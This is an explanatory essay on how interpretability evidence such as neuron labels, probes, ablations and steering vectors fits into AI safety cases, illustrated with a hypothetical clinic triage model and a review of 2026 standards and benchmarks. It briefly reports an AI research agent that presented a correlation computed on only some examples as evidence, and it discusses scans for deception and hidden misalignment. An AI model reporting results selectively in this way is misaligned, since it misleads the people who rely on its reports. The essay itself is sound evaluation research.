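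The remedy is to test what the explanation predicts. If the neuron means "made in Italy", it should respond to Parmesan cheese and ignore an American shotgun. Cammarata's V-shape account does better than the Italian one, since it covers pool tables and bullet trains and explains why round shapes have the opposite effect. Researchers could test the whole audit in a similar way by having one group describe the neurons and another predict, from the descriptions alone, which new texts will activate them. They should also run the test on a network with random weights, because descriptions of SAE features from random networks have done surprisingly well on such tests. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper with details of the language-model experiments.

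### What the claim would change

If the audit holds up, researchers would have good labels for most of a model's parts, far more than 3% of its concepts. The labels would help them think of new test messages and trace failures they had seen. But a label describes when a neuron is active, so researchers would still need ablation or patching to find out how the neuron affects the reply.

Nanda worries mainly about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, as well as larger groups, so nobody could inspect them one by one. The triage model has the same problem on a smaller scale. The clinic could have perfect labels for "swollen lips", "hoarse voice" and "new tablets" and still not know whether the three together lead to an ambulance.

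Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron one explains narrows the possibilities for its neighbours. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one fuzzy concept such as deception from a mass of unexplained neurons. He also thinks larger models are easier to understand because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. This contradicts a sceptical position described in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that faithful explanations of more complex systems become too complex to be useful. Cammarata calls his strongest conclusion, that this approach might be most of what the field needs, highly speculative.

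His proposal is still interesting for deployment because it addresses the weakest part of the case for scans. A nearly complete map might raise the detection rate from 60% to 99%, and a clean result would then reduce the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.1%. But the audit doesn't measure detection. To show that the map improves it, auditors would have to find more planted faults with the neuron labels than without them. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) also distinguishes making a model more legible from showing that people can identify or prevent its dangerous behaviour.

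### Where a finding fits in a safety case

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the clinic, these might be:

- In tests, the model misses no more than an agreed share of emergencies.
- The test messages are a fair guide to the clinic's real ones.
- Nurses catch most of the remaining misses before patients act on them.
- The clinic retests the system whenever the model or its patients change.

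An internal finding could support the claim that the tests are a fair guide. If patching showed that the model's replies depend on symptoms and not on how doctors phrase them, the test results would be more likely to hold for patients who write in slang. A probe could support the claim about nurses if the clinic used it to select which messages they read. For that use, the clinic needs only the probe's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

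A finding can also count against the safety case. If ablation showed that the model ignores hoarse voices, the developer would have to withdraw the claim that the tests are a fair guide, or add hoarse patients to them. Because a single confirmed finding is enough to force such a change, interpretability is better suited to challenging a safety case than to completing one.

Interpretability findings are riskiest to rely on when they support a claim such as "the model contains no dangerous mechanism". The evidence is then a scan that found nothing, and the claim depends on a detection rate that nobody has established. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report avoids relying on interpretability in this way, because its claim about hidden misalignment also draws on other kinds of evidence. Readers can check any safety case for this dependence by removing the interpretability findings and seeing whether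 the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the decision depends on those findings, and the developer should be able to give their error rates.

A safety case also has to persuade people who can't repeat the measurements. One reader of Nanda's post doubted that internal evidence alone would convince others that a model was deceptive, and a hospital shown a graph of activations might well be unconvinced too. Developers can instead use an internal finding to look for an input on which the model visibly fails, such as the message about the bee sting, and show the hospital the reply.

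## Standards proposed for interpretability claims

A hospital that can't repeat a developer's measurements can still ask which checks the developer ran. Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of checks, but several groups proposed their own in 2026. Each group was responding to a different kind of failure, so the lists only partly overlap. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were fully independent, because Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford is an author of four of the proposals.

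### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers score each kind of method in its own way. They judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it rebuilds activations and a steering vector by how much it changes the replies, although people use both to steer models. To make methods comparable, the survey proposes five dimensions, each with several possible measures:

| Dimension | What researchers check | One measure |
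|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correlation between score and effect across inputs |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Share of inputs on which replacing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new seeds, settings or wording | Average similarity of the features found with different seeds |
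| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | The necessity score described earlier |
| Human interpretability | Whether explanations help people | Accuracy at predicting the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus accuracy without it |

Suppose a method gives a pair of attention heads in the triage model importance scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three emergency messages. When researchers replace both heads, the probability of an ambulance recommendation falls by 10, 40 and 30 points. The correlation between the scores and the drops is −0.65, and the heads matter least on the message where the method rated them highest. Completeness depends on the threshold for a meaningful effect. The heads cover two of the three messages if the threshold is 20 points and all three if it is 10.

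A poor baseline can inflate some of the measures. For an SAE, another measure of completeness is

loss recovery = (loss with SAE − loss with ablation)/(original loss − loss with ablation)

where loss is the model's average error in predicting text. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.1 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 7.0, the SAE recovers 98%. If researchers use the average activation instead and the loss rises only to 3.0, the same SAE recovers 90%. Barez and colleagues allow either baseline, so a reader needs to know which one the researchers chose.

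Predicting what a model will do is also different from noticing that it is wrong. A nurse could learn to predict that the model will send patients with swollen lips to a pharmacist and still think this is good advice. Barez and colleagues propose another measure that is closer to what the clinic needs. It is the share of errors people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without one.

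The proposed protocol has five steps. Researchers choose the model, layers and behaviour and say what would count as success. They then pick baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, and run the method with several seeds and settings. They measure all five dimensions and report everything, including failures and behaviour they couldn't explain. But the suggested baselines are all other ways of reading or dividing up activations, so a steering vector could beat all of them and still do worse than an extra sentence in the prompt.

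Barez and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They admit that other measures might be equally good, that their thresholds may have no theoretical basis, and that a method's score can depend on the task. Measuring everything takes a lot of resources, and studies with people are slow and subjective.

### Claims that new cases could refute

An explanation can fit every input that researchers tried and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues, who want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, give an example from translation. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or "male", in which case it is translating correctly. Researchers can't tell which by testing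 sentences like those in the training data, but they can by testing a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

A claim is falsifiable in their sense only if the supposed component keeps the same role across contexts, researchers can predict what changing it will do, and they say what result would count as failure.

Lee and colleagues think researchers could also use internal findings to design new tests. If a model's directions for profession and gender overlap, researchers could write sentences in which the two conflict and check whether the model mistranslates them. In the clinic, a developer who found an overlap between "allergic reaction" and "new tablets" might write the message about the bee sting. Lee and colleagues concede that several accounts of a model's geometry can fit the same failure, so the new test has to be one for which those accounts predict different results.

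### Stating the assumptions

Suppose the triage model misses heart attacks after researchers delete a direction. To conclude that the model relied on that direction, they must assume that the deletion removed nothing else it needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers write such assumptions down. Under their proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim. They would also name the strategy that links their experiment to the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

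The idea of stating the assumptions behind interpretability claims comes from econometrics. Economists still disagree about what causes what, but a reader of an economics paper can usually see which assumption to challenge. In activation patching, for instance, researchers assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the score reflects the behaviour of interest. Researchers who use SAEs assume that the features are the model's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. There is evidence against this last assumption. In 2025, Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model and found that about a third of the features in the larger SAE were absent from the smaller one.

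Lin and Liu picked ten well-known papers to find out how often researchers disclose their assumptions, and one person coded each paper. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some. None included a full test that could have refuted the causal claim. Five treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it needed, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu say that ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no section on assumptions would be consistent with up to 26% of all papers having one.

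In a second audit, two coders independently assessed 30 papers. Lin and Liu report that none contained a section on assumptions either. But the coders saw only basic details such as the title, abstract, venue and year, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu's headline claim goes beyond this result, which is evidence only about abstracts.

The coders also gave the same rating for disclosure on only 57% of the papers. Researchers usually correct such a figure for lucky agreement:

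κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, measured by κ, was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that they would have agreed on about 42% of papers by chance. Lin and Liu argue that the low κ supports their case, since readers evidently can't tell whether a paper has stated its assumptions. A low κ might also mean that the coding rules were vague. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on how many papers omit their assumptions, because any causal conclusion rests on them.

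### Rerunning the code

None of these rules would reveal that the code doesn't do what the paper describes, and peer reviewers often lack the time or equipment to run it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents, to check interpretability research. One agent compares the claims with the evidence, others run the code and try to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and another tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

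In an evaluation of 30 research projects, over 90% failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, such as whether the results supported the conclusion. Human researchers produced ten of the projects. AI agents produced the other 20, half by trying to replicate established papers and half by exploring open questions. The failure rates therefore don't apply to published research in general.

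Many of the failures were mundane, such as a missing software package, but others affected the findings. In one project, an AI research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, but had calculated it on only some of the examples. The rerun gave 0.72. In another, code meant to check whether an answer was valid only checked whether it appeared on a list.

The scoring makes failures look more common, because Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. If the system wrongly failed a sound item in one run out of 20, with independent errors, a flawless project with ten items would fail at least one of them 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30). But three human experts also identified 87 failures, almost three per project. The system caught 67 of these and raised 51 issues that the experts had missed.

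Overall, the system and the experts agreed on more than 80% of judgements. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions of the system that couldn't run the code, which is good evidence that reading a paper is a poor substitute for running its code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, though, and each project was assessed by only one of them.

### Continuous review

Researchers can reach conflicting conclusions even when their code is sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of network performs an algebraic operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

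Useful corrections often appear outside papers, where they are easy to lose. One forum commenter applied a stricter test to the circuit that GPT-2 supposedly uses for the sentences about Mary and John, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and small criticisms at any time, and debate which checks should become standard. Software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and alert people who rely on the claim if an assumption proves false.

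They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that detects heart attacks. The auditors collect the code and data, check the test messages and reproduce the main results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". This can rise even if the model comes no closer to choosing "urgent" over the alternative. Suppose the model's scores, before it turns them into probabilities, are 1 for "urgent", 2 for "routine" and 3 for an irrelevant word:

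P(urgent) = e¹/(e¹ + e² + e³) ≈ 9%

If a patch lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, P(urgent) rises to 24%, although "urgent" still scores one point below "routine". The auditors recalculate the results using the difference between the two scores, find that several supposedly important components have little or no effect, and reject the study for clinical use until someone repeats it.

The difference in scores has problems too. Wu and colleagues criticised a similar measure because the gap between scores can halve without changing any answer. Counting how many replies changed would be simpler for a clinic.

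Lan and colleagues had not recruited users for the platform when they published the proposal in July 2026. Checking other people's work also does little for a researcher's career, as they acknowledge. They hope public portfolios of reviews and replications will change this, but software alone probably can't.

### Whether a finding is useful

A finding can be true and reproducible without helping anyone. Under the six-item checklist by Orgad and colleagues, researchers should define the problem they want to solve, identify who could act on the finding, propose a specific action, test that action, use realistic models and data, and judge the outcome by practical measures. The last item includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve".

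This test is hard to pass. In the AxBench comparison, for example, prompting beat every steering method. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

When a finding is meant for clinicians or other users, Orgad and colleagues propose measuring whether it improves users' decisions or speed, whether users understand it, and whether they get consistent explanations for slightly different versions of the same case. This part of the proposals is the most relevant to the clinic's nurses.

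### Shared benchmarks

Benchmarks make comparisons easier because they test every method on the same tasks. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) has one track for finding the components behind a behaviour and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. On the second track, distributed alignment search performed best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

*RAVEL* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate a single attribute, such as the country a city is in. Researchers might swap the part of an activation that supposedly holds the country, then check that the model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language doesn't. A version of distributed alignment search scored highest here too, but the same researchers designed both that version and the benchmark.

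*SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on eight measures, including practical tasks such as removing a model's knowledge of a subject. SAEs that scored better on the usual technical measures, such as reconstruction, were not reliably better at the practical tasks. A developer who cites only a reconstruction score therefore gives the clinic little evidence that the SAE is useful.

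### The proposals side by side

The proposals mostly concern the middle of the five claims, which run from decodability through use, intended change and deployment conditions to safety:

| Proposal | What it requires | Claims it tests | Pass mark | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Results on five dimensions, with baselines | Use, and partly intended change | None | None |
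| Lee and colleagues | Claims that tests could refute, others can reproduce and new inputs can confirm | Use, and partly deployment conditions | None | None |
| Lin and Liu | A list of causal assumptions, at least one of them tested | Use and intended change | Disclosure, whatever the result | None |
| Lan and colleagues | Open records and continuous review | Whichever claim reviewers examine | Left to the community | None |
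| Orgad and colleagues | A specific, tested action | Intended change, and partly deployment conditions | Better than prompting and fine-tuning | None |
| Bai and colleagues | Code that runs and reproduces the results | Whichever claim the code tests | Pass or fail on each item | None |
| MIB and RAVEL | Scores on shared tasks | Use | Ranking only | Voluntary |
| SAEBench | Scores for an SAE on eight measures | Decodability and intended change | Ranking only | Voluntary |

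None of the proposed standards tests whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Orgad and colleagues set the most useful pass mark, but it is relative to how well other methods perform. A steering vector that corrects 12 of 79 missed emergencies would pass if the best prompt corrects ten, even though the clinic would still have 67 misses.

Enforcement is the weakest part of these proposals. Conferences could make some of these checks a condition of publication, but Orgad and colleagues note that reviewers can accept a paper for a new method even if the paper doesn't show that the method is useful. Companies also don't need a conference's approval to publish results in a system card.

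### The triage study, item by item

Basu and colleagues concluded in their triage study that mechanistic methods "cannot" correct a model's errors. The study illustrates what the combined requirements would add to a paper.

| Requirement | What the study provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | SAE edits that changed nothing, so there is no effect to compare with the features' scores | No |
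| Completeness | A best vector that changed the recorded result for 23 of 144 hazards | Low |
| Stability | Cross-validation for the probe, but apparently only one random direction for steering | Partly |
| Causal validity | An ablation in Steerling, but no false-alarm counts under steering | Partly |
| Human interpretability | No test with care coordinators | No |
| Falsifiable claim | A "cannot" that one successful repair would refute | Yes |
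| Reproducible result | No published rerun of the 400 cases | Unknown |
| Predictive claim | Held-out cases for the probe, none mentioned for the vector | Partly |
| Tested assumptions | A second list of phrases for scoring replies | Partly |
| Clear goal and audience | Evidence for regulators on whether oversight can correct errors | Yes |
| Realistic setting | 200 real messages, but only 12 real hazards | Partly |
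| Prompting and fine-tuning | No comparison with either | No |

The ablation gives a necessity score. Steerling normally detected 47 of the 132 hazards written by a physician. With the hazard concepts set to zero it lost 25 of these and gained 17 others, which left 39:

necessity = 1 − 39/47 ≈ 0.17

Steerling detected 44 with random concepts set to zero, for a score of 0.06. Zeroing the hazard concepts changed 42 results, while zeroing random concepts changed 55. The hazard concepts still appear slightly more necessary because gains and losses cancel out in the necessity score. A clinic should ask for both counts.

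One of the stability measures is misleading because a vector that works should do more as its strength increases, and the measure counts this as instability. Barez and colleagues define sensitivity to a setting as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. The separator vector had net gains of 0, 10 and 15 hazards at strengths of 1, 5 and 10, so its sensitivity to strength is 15/8.3, or 1.8, which makes it look unstable.

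The scoring assumption better shows what disclosure can achieve. The more generous list of phrases removes much of the gap between what Qwen represents and what it does, so by Lin and Liu's standard, Basu and colleagues should have explained its effect.

The five dimensions do not include a positive control for the SAE edits, the check that would have helped most. Lan and colleagues come closest to asking for one, because they want researchers to try a method on a known mechanism before applying it to an unknown one. Rerunning the code might also have resolved the question in an afternoon.

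### Objections

The most obvious objection to these standards is the expense. A team that tried every combination of five seeds, four settings and five paraphrases would need 100 runs, even before recruiting anyone for a human study. But a developer who wants a probe only as a flag can skip the necessity score and spend the money on testing error rates. Reruns also take fairly little time. Bai and colleagues' experts took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate a project by hand, which is little compared with the work of producing one.

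Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large model, so a method could score well on every measure and still be wrong. Jonas and Kording gave neuroscientists a similar warning in 2017, when they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip whose design is fully known. The results looked plausible but didn't reveal how the chip works.

Interpretability researchers can test their methods on networks with known mechanisms. Tracr turns a written program into a transformer, and the benchmark InterpBench supplies 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. Researchers can't be sure which procedure a normally trained network has learned, but a network forced to learn a particular procedure may not resemble the models that companies deploy. Failure on an artificial network is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, while success is only weak evidence that the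 method works on deployed models.

Another problem with benchmarks is that when researchers compete for a high score, some will find ways to raise it that don't carry over to other tasks. MIB keeps some of its test data private, which prevents people from fitting their methods to the answers, but they can still design methods that suit only MIB's few tasks. SAEBench suggests that researchers have already, to some extent, raised reconstruction scores in ways that don't carry over.

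Some researchers worry that strict standards would discourage exploration. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Early studies of small transformers are a good example. They found "induction heads", attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has seen before, and Orgad and colleagues report that this discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. A requirement to beat prompting would have ruled those studies out.

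Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work doesn't need an immediate use, and Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements. Minimal requirements are reasonable for a paper that offers a hypothesis. They are much harder to justify when a developer cites the same paper as a reason to trust a product, because the developer is then making a stronger claim than the researchers did. Standards should therefore depend on how someone uses a finding. Checklists can also give false reassurance, and Lan and colleagues caution that passing an audit doesn't automatically make a study robust.

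### What a clinic would still need

None of the proposals tells a clinic how good is good enough, because that depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the clinic receives 100,000 messages a year, one in 1,000 describes an emergency, and the model's reply is wrong for half of those. That makes 50 dangerous replies, and suppose the clinic will accept no more than five reaching patients. The probe and the nurses together must catch 45 of the 50:

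probe's sensitivity × share of flagged emergencies that nurses recognise ≥ 0.90

If nurses recognise 80% of the emergencies they see, no probe is good enough, because even a perfect one would leave ten dangerous replies. If they recognise 95%, the probe needs a sensitivity of about 95% on the emergencies that the model gets wrong. The developer would need to test the probe on 59 such emergencies without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence.

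The proposals also offer little guidance on model updates. Lan and colleagues propose that auditors record exactly which version of a model they tested, and suggest that hospitals could repeat an audit over time. But nobody has established how large an update must be to invalidate earlier results.

Finally, someone has to check the claims. Orgad and colleagues think regulators still largely lack a way to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its weights are public. If the model is proprietary, an outside assessor may not see its activations at all. A hospital could address part of this problem in its purchase contract by requiring the developer to name the tested version, give an independent assessor enough access to rerun the main results, report the probe's misses and false alarms on the hospital's own messages, and repeat the tests after every update.
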